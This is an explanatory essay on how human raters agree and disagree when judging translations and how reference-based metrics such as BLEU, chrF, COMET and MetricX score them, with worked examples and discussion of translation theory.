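People might agree on whether a translation is accurate but disagree on whether it sounds natural. *CoPiT* (Bayarsaikhan, Kim and Chang, 2026), a paper on translating Mongolian written in its traditional script, compares the two judgments directly. For each target language, six bilingual raters scored translations from 1 to 5 for adequacy and for fluency, which the instructions defined as both grammar and naturalness.

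| Target language | Alpha for adequacy | Alpha for fluency | Fluency scores at most one point apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.630 | 0.263 | 73% |
| Korean | 0.639 | 0.274 | 78% |
| Russian | 0.618 | 0.635 | 81% |

English and Korean fit the expectation well, but Russian doesn't fit it at all. Most disagreements about fluency were small, and Bayarsaikhan and colleagues suggest that some raters consistently used the upper or lower part of the scale. If so, the raters may have had similar views about which translations were more fluent.

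This result is weak evidence for two reasons. The test covered only 12 sentences, each translated by 14 systems. The raters were also native speakers of Mongolian who were proficient in English, Korean or Russian, so their disagreement about fluency could reflect different levels of proficiency. Native speakers of English might have agreed more about the English translations.

In *How well do Large Language Models handle Machine Translation?* (2026), 132 native Czech speakers rated translations from Spanish by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on five-point scales for grammar and naturalness. They rated grammar higher than naturalness, and marketing texts higher than literary ones.

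These averages show that readers noticed a difference between correct Czech and natural Czech, but not whether they agreed about particular translations. An average naturalness score of 3.5 could come from readers split evenly between 3 and 4, or between 2 and 5.

### A high figure that shows little

Some studies report much higher agreement. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had two annotators rate each of 1,000 translations from English into Bengali and Hindi. The average agreement was 0.87, and agreement was lowest on clarity, which included fluency, at 0.82.

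These numbers are not comparable with an alpha or an AC1, because Alam and colleagues used a different index, r<sub>wg</sub>. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' variance to the largest variance the scale allows. On a five-point scale, that maximum occurs when one annotator gives a 1 and the other a 5. Two annotators who always differed by exactly one point would still get about 0.9.

The translations also averaged 4.39 out of 5. When most scores are 4s and 5s, annotators will rarely differ by more than a point, whatever they think of a particular translation. The index shows that few disagreements were extreme, but not whether both annotators preferred the same translations, which someone choosing between two good systems needs to know.

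### Clear errors and good alternatives

The results may vary because speakers agree when one translation is clearly faulty and disagree when both are good. Ferstler and colleagues' findings fit this explanation, since agreement rose from 63.7% overall to 79.5% on passages where both readers thought one translation was significantly better. Even on those passages, the two readers chose opposite translations about one time in five.

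The same researchers found readers nearly unanimous in a smaller test. They had one of the Japanese novels translated into Spanish, French and Polish, and one of the Polish novels into Japanese, and asked five native speakers to compare the results with the published human translations. The readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages (93%), or 86 of 89 excluding the one French reader.

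The faults were easier to see in these languages. The Polish machine translation had "posthumous press articles" where the human translator had written the word for "obituary". Across the languages, four of the five readers correctly identified the machine translation. But each translation had only one reader, except the Polish, which had two. The result therefore mostly shows a shared leaning towards human translators, and is weak evidence of whether two readers of the same text would agree. Several of the readers were also researchers or volunteers rather than outside recruits.

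Kim and colleagues' rankings show the same pattern, but only weakly. Raters ranked the professional's revision above the main machine revision 60% of the time in segments with names or pronouns that depended on text at least 15 sentences earlier, where models tend to confuse who is who. In these segments, the professional's revision led by an average of 0.35 points on a four-point scale. In the other segments it led by 0.05 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

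The cultural benchmark allows a broader test because its seven models differed widely in quality. If people agree most about bad translations, agreement should rise from the top of this table to the bottom.

| Model | Average quality of whole emails (0–3) | Observed agreement on phrases, with partial credit | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.10 | 0.779 | 0.391 | 0.426 |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.97 | 0.779 | 0.363 | 0.430 |
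| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.84 | 0.748 | 0.354 | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.72 | 0.709 | 0.365 | 0.233 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1.60 | 0.689 | 0.426 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 | 1.47 | 0.715 | 0.492 | 0.187 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 1.09 | 0.730 | 0.592 | 0.227 |

The three weakest models have the three highest alpha values for agreement between raters, but the two best models have much higher AC2 values than the others. The observed agreement is also highest for the best models, so raters were not more likely to give matching scores to poor translations.

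Alpha behaves differently because it compares the disagreement about each phrase with the variation across all phrases. A weak model translates some phrases well and others badly, which gives raters large differences to agree on. A strong model's scores cluster near the top, so any remaining disagreement is large by comparison. The pattern therefore holds when raters separate good translations from bad ones, but not when they decide how bad a particular translation is.

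Raters also disagreed about idioms and puns, even though these translations scored poorly. Idioms scored 1.65 and puns 1.45, compared with about 2.2 for holiday names and cultural references. Puns had the lowest alpha of the four categories (0.307), and idioms had by far the lowest AC2 (0.107). One speaker may consider a literal translation of an idiom a clear error, while another may find it understandable but slightly odd.

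The readers of the novels differed in a similar way when they rated each version on its own, before comparing the two. Their agreement, measured by AC2, was 0.616 for the human translations and 0.216 for the machine translations, although the machine versions had more than twice as many words marked as poor. Part of that gap may come from the coefficient, because AC2 tends to be higher when ratings cluster, and the human translations' ratings clustered near the top. Readers agreed well on whether a human translation was acceptable for publication (0.765), but hardly at all on whether a machine translation kept them immersed in the story (0.057) or whether they wanted to read on (0.089).

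## Why fluent speakers disagree and whether one best translation exists

When two raters choose different translations, they may have different preferences, or one may have overlooked a mistake, and the split vote looks the same in either case. Some disagreements would disappear if raters had more time or information, but others would remain however carefully they worked. The disagreements that remain are better evidence against a single best translation.

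### Missed errors and strictness

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in translated news articles and then review and correct a set of marks. Some translators reviewed their own marks and others reviewed a colleague's, but none of them knew whose marks they had.

| For every 100 existing marks | Own, Chinese–English | Colleague's, Chinese–English | Own, English–German | Colleague's, English–German |
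|---|---|---|---|---|
| deleted | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.2 | 20.9 |
| changed | 7.8 | 12.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| kept | 81.3 | 61.9 | 83.4 | 67.3 |
| new marks added | 30.1 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 54.6 |

When translators reviewed error marks on Chinese–English translations, they deleted about 11% of their own and 25% of a colleague's. Since they deleted some of their own marks too, not all of that 25% reflects a difference of opinion. Even when reviewing their own marks, they added almost three for each one they deleted, so their first lists of errors were far from complete.

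Two raters can disagree just because each misses some of the errors in a translation. Suppose a passage has ten errors that both raters would accept if someone pointed them out, and each rater independently notices five. On average, they will notice only two or three of the same errors, so they may prefer different translations.

But oversight doesn't explain all disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared answers from language models. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than 25% of those cases were pure annotation error. The examples were not translations, in which errors may be easier to miss. Raters can also disagree about what an error is. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators sometimes blamed the translation for a fault that was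 already in the source.

Raters also differ in how much they penalise. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had six professional raters per language pair assess similar amounts of translated text from the same ten human and machine sources. The raters' average penalties ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment for English–German and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese–English.

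A rater's strictness usually affects the scores they give rather than the translation they choose, but it can break a tie. A lenient rater might accept both "There is nothing we can do about it" and "One can do nothing about that", while a strict one takes a point off the second for style.

### Experts and non-experts

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026), 13 professional translators evaluated English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 task using a new protocol called RATE. They found an average of 4.66 errors per segment, while WMT's own annotators had found 0.65. They spent a median of 6.31 minutes on each translated segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators.

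A third group, made up of in-house evaluators, helps to explain the gap. They were native Russian speakers with advanced English who did not need a translation degree, and they used nearly the same ESA procedure as WMT. They found 3.34 errors per segment in a median of 2.46 minutes, so about two-thirds of the gap closed without professional translators or the new protocol. Popov and colleagues stress the choice of annotators, but this group also spent over four times as long as WMT's annotators, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

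The professionals' marks covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, which suggests that the professionals found the same errors and many more. This figure is probably too high, because the calculation counts a segment as 100% covered if WMT's annotators marked nothing in it. The professionals and the in-house group, who both worked more slowly, make a better comparison. The professionals found 65% of the errors that the in-house group marked, and the in-house group found 52% of those that the professionals marked, so even careful raters produced quite different lists of errors.

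Older studies compared agreement among experts with agreement among non-experts. In 2018, Microsoft researchers said their system had matched human translators on Chinese–English news. For *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank a human translation, Microsoft's output and Google Translate's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.254 between the professionals and 0.130 among the researchers. The professionals also saw a larger gap between the human translation and Microsoft's than the researchers did.

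But there was only one pair of professionals, and a kappa of 0.254 is still low. Part of the difference may also come from language background, since all three researchers were native speakers of Chinese judging English, while one of the professionals was a native speaker of English.

Expertise may also change what raters prefer. Freitag and colleagues included a German translation that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as they could. Using scores from 0 to 6, professionals ranked it third of ten, above every machine translation, and crowd workers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues took this as evidence that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one paraphrased text and the crowd's averages ran only from 4.85 to 5.31. If they are right, though, adding more crowd workers would only make the preference for literal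 translations look more certain.

### Missing context

A rater who sees only "Da kann man nichts machen" has to imagine who is speaking. One rater may picture an airline clerk and another a friend on a station platform, and they may choose different translations for that reason alone.

Raters in Microsoft's evaluation saw the sentences in random order. Toral and colleagues kept them in order and showed the source sentences before and after each one, but they changed other things too, so their results don't isolate the effect of context. They cite a parallel study by Läubli and colleagues that does, in which raters preferred human translations more strongly when judging whole documents than isolated sentences. Context can therefore change which translation people prefer, though this doesn't show that it makes them agree more.

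Raters often disagree about what fits the context, even when they have plenty of it. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared three independent rounds of error marks on WMT data from 2023, most of it in long passages. They measured agreement with F1, which is 1 if two raters mark all the same errors and 0 if they share none. For errors that raters labelled "inappropriate for context", F1 was only 0.07.

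### Region and generation

Speakers of the same language may each prefer the usage they grew up with. In *FRMT*, Riley, Dozat and colleagues (2022) had translators from Brazil, Portugal, mainland China and Taiwan translate English Wikipedia sentences for readers in their own region. Professional raters from both regions of each language then marked errors in both versions. The average penalty was 1.73 points for translations made for the rater's own region and 3.55 for those made for the other region. Since raters from each region judged both versions, the gap can't be explained by one region having better translators.

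Much of the difference is in vocabulary. A bus is an *ônibus* in Brazil and an *autocarro* in Portugal. The effect was strongest in sentences the researchers had chosen because they contained such words, so ordinary text would probably show a smaller effect. Grammar varies too. "On 17 May" is "em 17 de maio" in the Brazilian translation and "a 17 de maio" in the Portuguese one. The raters from Portugal were also stricter, giving translations for either region about two more penalty points than the Brazilians did.

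*P3B3* (2026) reports that language models often default to Brazilian Portuguese even when the context suggests Portugal. A rater in Lisbon may then mark down a translation that a rater in São Paulo finds natural, although both are native speakers.

People don't easily learn to like another region's usage. *What do we learn when we adapt to reading regional constructions?* tested sentences like "The lawn needs mowed", which are grammatical in some American dialects. Participants rated them far below sentences like "The lawn needs to be mowed" and only slightly above ungrammatical ones like "The lawn needs mow". Exposure to the construction during the experiment did not raise their ratings.

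Age and exposure to other languages also affect which translation a speaker finds natural. In *English Adjectives and Estonian Nouns*, Estonian speakers who knew more English and had more exposure to it gave higher ratings to sentences that mixed the two languages. Younger Estonians tend to be more proficient in English, so an older and a younger rater might disagree about an English loanword in a translation.

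English has a similar dispute over singular "they", which a translator might use for "Jemand hat seinen Schirm vergessen" ("Someone has forgotten their umbrella"). The review *What do they mean?* cites a study in which 94% of participants accepted "they" as a generic pronoun and 67% accepted it for a non-binary person. Other studies in the review found that some people reject the pronoun because of their views on correct grammar.

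Linguists disagree about how much native speakers differ. *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax* describes both a long-standing consensus that they share essentially the same grammar and recent challenges to it. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* summarises one challenge, from an experiment in which Polish adults added dative endings to invented nouns. Although the endings are highly predictable, individual scores ranged from 29% to 100%, and people with larger vocabularies did better.

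By contrast, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) cites large-scale tests in which speakers' judgments closely matched those in the linguistics literature. The two findings are compatible. Speakers can largely agree about grammar and still disagree about translation, because raters of good translations mostly choose between sentences they all consider grammatical.

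### Fidelity against naturalness

Two raters can notice the same things about a translation and still choose differently because one cares more about fidelity and the other about naturalness. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) gives three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", with human ratings.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
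|---|---|---|
| Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches. | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Ich habe Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches ausgestellt. | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus. | 25.0 | 23.0 |

The version with *gab* ("gave") is less precise about the issuing, and the one with *stellte ... aus* uses a past tense found mostly in formal writing. If a rater takes a weighted average of the two scores, the *gab* version ranks first when accuracy gets less than about 19% of the weight, *stellte ... aus* when it gets more than about 71%, and *habe ... ausgestellt* in between. Raters who agree on every number in the table could therefore still choose three different translations because they weight accuracy differently.

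Lim and colleagues studied two collections of rated translations, one by learner translators and one from WMT, and found that for most source segments, the more accurate translations tended to be less fluent. Across the whole WMT collection, however, accuracy and fluency rose together, probably because translations of easy sentences are both more accurate and more fluent than translations of hard ones. A relationship that reverses when groups are pooled is called Simpson's paradox. The learner collection did not show the reversal, since its overall correlation was also slightly negative.

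The explanation that Lim and colleagues offer starts from a standard formula for the probability of a translation *y* given a source *x*:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The first factor on the right measures how well *y* preserves the source, and the second how likely *y* is as text in the target language. Among translations with about the same overall probability, the product is roughly constant, so if one factor is higher, the other must be lower. The trade-off should therefore be strongest among good translations, which is what their simulations showed. But across segments, the correlation between the trade-off's strength according to a translation model and its strength in human ratings was close to zero, so the formula does not predict which sentences will divide raters.

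Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that it is practically impossible for a system to be both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. In their example, "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", the German noun shows that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" sounds normal but loses that information, and preserving it with "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd.

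Their argument has four steps.

1. A system's accuracy is the average score that a metric gives its translations when it compares them with a reference, the source or both.
2. Naturalness belongs to the system's output as a whole. Call the distribution of everything it writes *Q*, and the distribution of text originally written in the target language *R*. The system is perfectly natural only if *Q* = *R*, so that no reader could reliably tell its output from original writing.
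3. Take a system with the highest possible accuracy. Its output has some distribution *Q\**, and it is perfectly natural only if *Q\** happens to equal *R*. Since *R* must not depend on the translation data, an exact match would be an extraordinary coincidence.
4. Let *A*(*N*) be the best accuracy available to any system with naturalness of at least *N*. Raising *N* can only rule systems out, so *A*(*N*) can never rise. If the distance between *Q* and *R* also meets a mathematical condition called convexity, the curve bends downwards. Near the extremes, a small gain in one quality then costs a lot of the other.

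The argument depends mostly on the third step. If *R* could depend on the translation data, one could set it equal to *Q\** and the conflict would vanish. Flamich and colleagues acknowledge this but rule out such a dependence, because what sounds natural in English should not depend on whether the source was German or Japanese. The step is also weaker if several systems tie for the highest accuracy, since only one of them would need to match *R*. A system has more freedom to choose natural translations when a sentence has many equally accurate ones.

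The definition of naturalness also differs from the everyday one. Faithful translations of German newspapers will mention the Bundestag more often than English newspapers do. If *R* is a sample of English newspapers, *Q* will differ from it even if every sentence sounds like natural English. Choosing *R* carefully can reduce this problem. The theorem does not define naturalness for individual sentences, and Flamich and colleagues agree that many translations are both accurate and fluent.

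Human ratings from WMT's 2024 task gave the theory some support. Better adequacy went with better fluency among the weaker systems, but tended to go with worse fluency among the best ones, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese.

The scores that Popov and colleagues' translators gave show that a small change in the weights given to fluency and accuracy can change a ranking. A human translation came first for fluency, with 87.08 out of 100, but third for accuracy, with 80.81. The system Dubformer scored 84.08 for fluency and came first for accuracy, with 83.65. With equal weights, the human translation's combined score is higher by less than a tenth of a point, but Dubformer's is higher if accuracy gets more than about 51% of the weight.

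Individual raters seem to weigh accuracy and fluency differently. One of Freitag and colleagues' English–German raters gave 32% fewer penalty points than average for accuracy but 27% more for fluency. Another gave close to the average number for accuracy and 30% fewer for fluency. These two raters worked on partly different documents, which may explain some of the contrast.

### Taste

Two raters from the same town who see the same context, miss nothing and give fidelity the same weight could still prefer different translations. One might like short sentences that the other finds abrupt. Differences like this may be why Ferstler and colleagues' readers so often marked different phrases in the same passage.

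Error marks seem to show the same thing, but less clearly. In Almaghout and colleagues' comparison, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.19 for phrases raters called awkward. It was also higher for major errors (0.45) than for minor ones (0.33). But F1 for grammar errors was 0.18, about the same as for awkward phrases, even though grammar is hardly a matter of taste. So some of the disagreement about awkwardness must come from raters overlooking phrases or using the labels differently. One of Freitag and colleagues' raters barely used the "awkward" category.

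A preference that looks like taste can also come from a belief, as when readers favour the version they think a human wrote. Evaluators can attribute a disagreement to taste only after ruling out the other causes, and few evaluations collect enough information to do that.

### How to separate the causes

The simplest test is to ask the same person twice. Suppose raters who see the same pairs again make the same choice 85% of the time, while two different raters agree 65% of the time. Assume that each rater has a settled preference for every pair but occasionally slips, independently of the other rater. When two raters really prefer the same version, they will agree 85% of the time. When they prefer different versions, slips will make them agree 15% of the time. If *t* is the share of pairs on which their real preferences match,

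0.85*t* + 0.15(1 − *t*) = 0.65

which gives *t* = 0.71. Without any slips, the two raters would still disagree on 29% of pairs, not far below the 35% observed. Slips would explain only a small part of their disagreement.

This calculation ignores that slips are probably more common when two translations are close in quality. Raters may also remember their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are, so the second round should come after a delay. Few studies report self-agreement, though *Contrastive ESA* (2026) measures it.

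An evaluator can test whether missing context causes the disagreement by showing one group of raters isolated sentences and another group the whole document. If the second group agrees more, raters in the first were probably imagining different situations. If both groups are equally divided, missing context is not the main cause, even if the most popular translation differs between them.

Letting raters see each other's reasons shows how much of their disagreement comes from oversight. Riley and colleagues let reviewers see earlier marks but not discuss them. For Chinese–English, the overlap between two independent raters' marks, measured by F1 on individual characters, was 0.306. It rose to 0.359 after one rater reviewed their own marks and another reviewed a third person's. For English–German, it rose from 0.324 to 0.394. Most of the disagreement remained, but copying can't explain the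 increases in overlap because the two sets of marks came from entirely different people.

Raters may also defer to existing error marks. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues planted random false error marks and found that reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One reviewer kept 79%. An evaluator who lets raters talk should therefore record their choices before and after the discussion. A rater may change a choice after noticing something they had missed, or may give way to a confident colleague and still have the same preference.

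Comparing groups works best when every group judges every version, as in the study of Brazilian and European Portuguese. The same design could compare age groups, or translators and ordinary readers. Evaluators could also borrow a check from *Intralingual Variation in Acceptability Judgments and Production*, which compares the variant each Russian speaker produces in one task with the variant they rate higher in another. Raters who consistently prefer the wording they would have written are probably judging by their own usage.

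### Is there a best translation?

One view is that every text has a best translation and that disagreement is noise. If so, more careful raters should agree more, and averaging enough of their ratings should reveal the best translation. The small gains from reviewing fit this view, as do cases where one translation contains a serious mistake that some raters missed. The view fits regional usage poorly, because each group's judgment is right for its own readers, and a majority vote between *ônibus* and *autocarro* would mostly reflect where the raters came from.

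Several translations may also be equally good. A rater who has to choose between them might pick almost at random and choose differently the next day. If so, we would expect many raters to declare a tie when they are allowed to. Ferstler and colleagues' readers agreed more often on passages where both saw a clear difference, which suggests that some of their other choices were close calls.

However, being unable to choose between two translations doesn't prove that they are equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang defends a test called the small-improvement argument. Suppose a rater can't decide between a plain translation and a lyrical one, and then a slightly clumsy word in the plain version is fixed. If the two had been equal, the rater should now prefer the improved version. If the rater still can't decide, the translations were never equal, and Chang would call them "on a par", meaning that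 they are comparable but neither better than the other nor equal. A single score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

On a third view, the best translation depends on its purpose. In *Toward a Science of Translating* (1964), Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, distinguished formal equivalence, which stays close to the form and content of the source, from dynamic equivalence, which tries to give new readers the same relationship to the message that the original readers had. One of Nida's examples is Paul's instruction to "greet one another with a holy kiss", which J. B. Phillips translated as "give one another a hearty handshake all around". A historian studying early Christian customs needs the version with the kiss, but an English congregation may better understand the warmth Paul intended from the version with the handshake.

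The German scholar Hans Vermeer went further in the late 1970s with skopos theory, named after the Greek word for "aim". It holds that the method of translation depends on the translation's purpose, which may differ from the original's. A translator could turn an advertisement into a persuasive advertisement in another language, or translate it literally for a lawyer checking its claims. The client should therefore specify in the instructions, usually called the brief, who will read the translation and why. Critics objected that the theory could justify almost any departure from the source, and Christiane Nord added a requirement that translators be loyal to the author as well as to the client and readers.

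This view explains much of the evidence. The brief should specify the region and the balance between fidelity and naturalness. A rater who prefers "My female teacher is nice" may be right if the text is a witness statement. Raters who aren't given a brief have to supply their own, so some of their disagreement will be about what the translation is for. But a brief rarely settles every choice. For example, "Write a warm, natural English version for adult readers of fiction" still leaves a translator with many options.

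Some of the remaining disagreement may be taste. Two readers can want the same kind of novel and prefer different sentences without either being wrong. But not all translation is a matter of taste. "Never mind" is a worse translation of "Da kann man nichts machen" than "It can't be helped" because it means something else.

### Quine's indeterminacy of translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine made a far more radical claim than the ordinary observation that a sentence has many good translations, though the two are easy to confuse. Quine imagined a linguist studying an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one means pointing at all of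 them.

The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which expression means "the same as". If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", that expression could mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the speaker's answers would still fit. According to Quine, linguists could write complete translation manuals that fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other. He also held that no further fact makes one of these manuals correct.

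That last point separates indeterminacy from a lack of evidence. Noam Chomsky objected that translation goes beyond its evidence just as all scientific theories do. Quine replied that a theory in physics still has a fact to get right or wrong, but a translation doesn't. Gareth Evans argued that the way words combine rules out many of the strange manuals. If speakers say "white gavagai" only when most of the animal is white, "rabbit part" is a poor translation of "gavagai", because a brown rabbit with a white foot also has a white part.

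Speakers can prefer different translations even if Quine's thesis is false and every word has a definite meaning. People who choose differently between "There is nothing we can do about it" and "It can't be helped" can agree completely about what the German sentence means, and can accept each other's choice as correct. A split vote among raters is therefore no evidence for the thesis. Nor would a unanimous vote be evidence against it, since all the raters might share one translation manual.

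## What happens when output is scored against one reference

BLEU gives "It can't be helped" a score of 0 when the reference is "There is nothing we can do about it". A single reference does the most harm when it happens to share one system's style, or when the systems translate better than the person who wrote the reference.

### BLEU step by step

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2001, and it was the most common metric for many years. It works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words.

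1. List the output's n-grams of one, two, three and four words.
2. For each length, calculate the precision, which is the share of those n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it. If the reference has one "it", the output "it it it it" gets a one-word precision of 1/4, not 4/4.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root.
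4. Multiply the result by the brevity penalty. This is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup>, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output.

Precision alone would favour fragments, so the score includes a brevity penalty. Every n-gram in the five-word fragment "we can do about it" occurs in the eight-word reference, so all four precisions are 1. The penalty of e<sup>1 − 8/5</sup> lowers the score to 0.55.

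The examples ignore capital letters and final full stops, split text into words only at spaces (so "can't" is one word) and use no smoothing (a correction for zero counts). Here are the precisions for "There is something we can do about it", which means the opposite of the reference.

| Length of n-gram | In the output | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 0.875 |
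| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 3 words | 6 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 4 words | 5 | 2 | 0.400 |

The product of the precisions is 0.125 and its fourth root is 0.59. Both sentences have eight words, so there is no brevity penalty and the BLEU score is 0.59.

"It can't be helped" shares only the word "it" with the reference. Its one-word precision is 1/4 and its two-, three- and four-word precisions are 0, so their geometric mean is 0. Splitting "can't" into "can" and "'t" would add a second matching word but no matching pair, so the score would stay at 0. A common form of smoothing replaces the first zero count with half a match, the next with a quarter and the next with an eighth. That raises the score to about 0.06, a tenth of what the mistranslation gets.

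BLEU was meant for whole test sets, not single sentences. It adds up the counts from all segments before it calculates the precisions, so they are rarely zero. But the good translation still contributes only one match out of ten n-grams, while the mistranslation contributes 17 out of 26.

### From shared characters to predicted ratings

The metric chrF compares sequences of one to six characters instead of words, so it gives partial credit for related forms such as "help" and "helped", which BLEU treats as different words. It combines precision with recall (the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the output) and gives recall more weight.

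| Output | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| There is something we can do about it | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| There's nothing you can do about it | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Nothing to be done | 0 | 0.25 |
| It can't be helped | 0 | 0.11 |

chrF gives all three good translations a higher score than BLEU does, but it still ranks the mistranslation first. Even the version that differs from the reference only in "there's" and "you" scores lower than the one with the opposite meaning.

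Learned metrics compare meanings instead of spellings. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a multilingual language model to turn the source, the output and the reference into vectors *s*, *h* and *r*, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It compares *h* with *s* and with *r* by multiplying the vectors element by element and by taking their absolute differences. A small neural network receives these comparisons, together with *h* and *r*, and predicts the score a human would give. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

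Comparing sentence vectors helps with paraphrases, because two sentences can have similar vectors without sharing any words. Rei and colleagues tested metrics on pairs of translations that people had scored more than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale. For English–German, BLEU scored the better translation higher in about 62% of pairs, chrF in 66% and a version of COMET trained on MQM scores in 70%. Even with such large differences in quality, all three were often wrong about individual segments.

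COMET's design favours the reference over the source. Its network receives the reference embedding *r* directly, but not the source embedding *s*. When Rei and colleagues tried adding *s*, it helped in only 8 of 18 language pairs, and by a negligible amount. They left it out because they thought the most important information came from the reference. This fits the finding that a wrong reference lowers COMET's score over ten times as much as a wrong source.

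Later metrics use the source more. Gain and colleagues ran the same test on XCOMET-XXL, a larger successor. Its average score fell from 0.85 to 0.44 with the wrong source and to 0.24 with the wrong reference, so the reference affected the score 1.5 times as much as the source. For Google's MetricX-24, the ratio was 1.68 for translations into English and 0.99 for translations out of English.

MetricX also learns from human ratings, but it can score a translation using the source, the reference or both. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained it first on direct scores and then on a mix of direct and MQM scores. They added to the training data artificial examples of bad translations that metrics tend to miss, such as fluent text unrelated to the source.

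Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) tested the next version with and without a reference in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. They measured accuracy as how often the model put two translations of a segment in the same order as the raters, counting ties. For English–German, accuracy was 55.5% with a reference and 54.8% without. For English–Spanish, it was 69.1% with and 69.3% without. References still help the model slightly in most of the comparisons, but it can do nearly as well without them.

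### Random mismatch and systematic bias

Random mismatches with the reference, such as "shop" for "store", largely cancel out over many segments, but systematic bias does not. Such bias can arise when only one of the systems being compared shares the reference's style.

Imagine two systems whose translations raters score at 85 out of 100 on average. One is literal and stays close to the structure of the source, while the other is freer. The translator who wrote the references chose a literal version for 70% of segments and a free one for 30%. A metric gives an average of 0.60 when the output and reference share a style and 0.30 when they don't. The expected scores are:

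- literal system: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51
- freer system: 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.39

The literal system scores 0.12 higher, although raters see no difference in quality. If each system's segment scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error in the table is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap.

| Segments in the test | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the freer system scores higher |
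|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | practically none |

With ten segments, the freer system has about a one-in-six chance of scoring higher. With a thousand, it has no chance, and a significance test would confirm the literal system's lead. If half the references were literal and half were free, the expected score gap would be zero, and a larger test would correctly show that the two systems are nearly equal.

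The bias can also hide a real improvement. If each extra point from raters added 0.01 to the metric's score, the freer system would need a 12-point lead among raters to tie on the metric.

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) compared three English–German translation systems. One learned only from existing translations. The other two also used ordinary German text. One of them translated it back into English to create extra training examples ("back-translation"), and the other used it to train a second model that rewrites the output to sound more natural.

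| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| existing translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 |
| with automatic rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 |
| with back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 |

Of the three systems, BLEU gave the highest score to the one that people rated lowest. The test set had 1,997 sentences, so random mismatch probably doesn't explain this. When linguists paraphrased the same references as heavily as they could, BLEU ranked the systems in the same order as the raters did. Freitag and colleagues ask whether researchers have wrongly discarded techniques that improved translation but lowered BLEU scores.

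### Literal wording in human references

Professional translators often follow the source phrase by phrase, even when a native writer would build the sentence differently. Freitag and colleagues give the example of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". A typical German translation keeps the order, with the bells first and the churches second. One paraphrase starts with the problems in Harlem's churches and says they make the bells fall silent. If the typical translation were the reference, a system that wrote the paraphrase would match few of the reference's longer n-grams.

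The same bias shows up in the matches that BLEU counts. For the system that people ranked first in WMT's 2019 English–German task, the most frequent four-part match with the reference was a comma, "sagte er" ("he said") and a full stop, which occurred 28 times. An equally accurate translation that mentioned the speaker at the start of the sentence would miss this match. With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were phrases like "Wheeling, West Virginia", which convey more of the content.

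Literal wording is also common in the human translations that developers use to train models. For *Lost in Literalism*, three expert translators examined samples from a training set built largely from the test and validation data of benchmarks such as WMT. They marked more than a fifth of the text as unnatural or too literal in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English examples. A model trained on these translations may pick up their style and then score well against references written in the same style.

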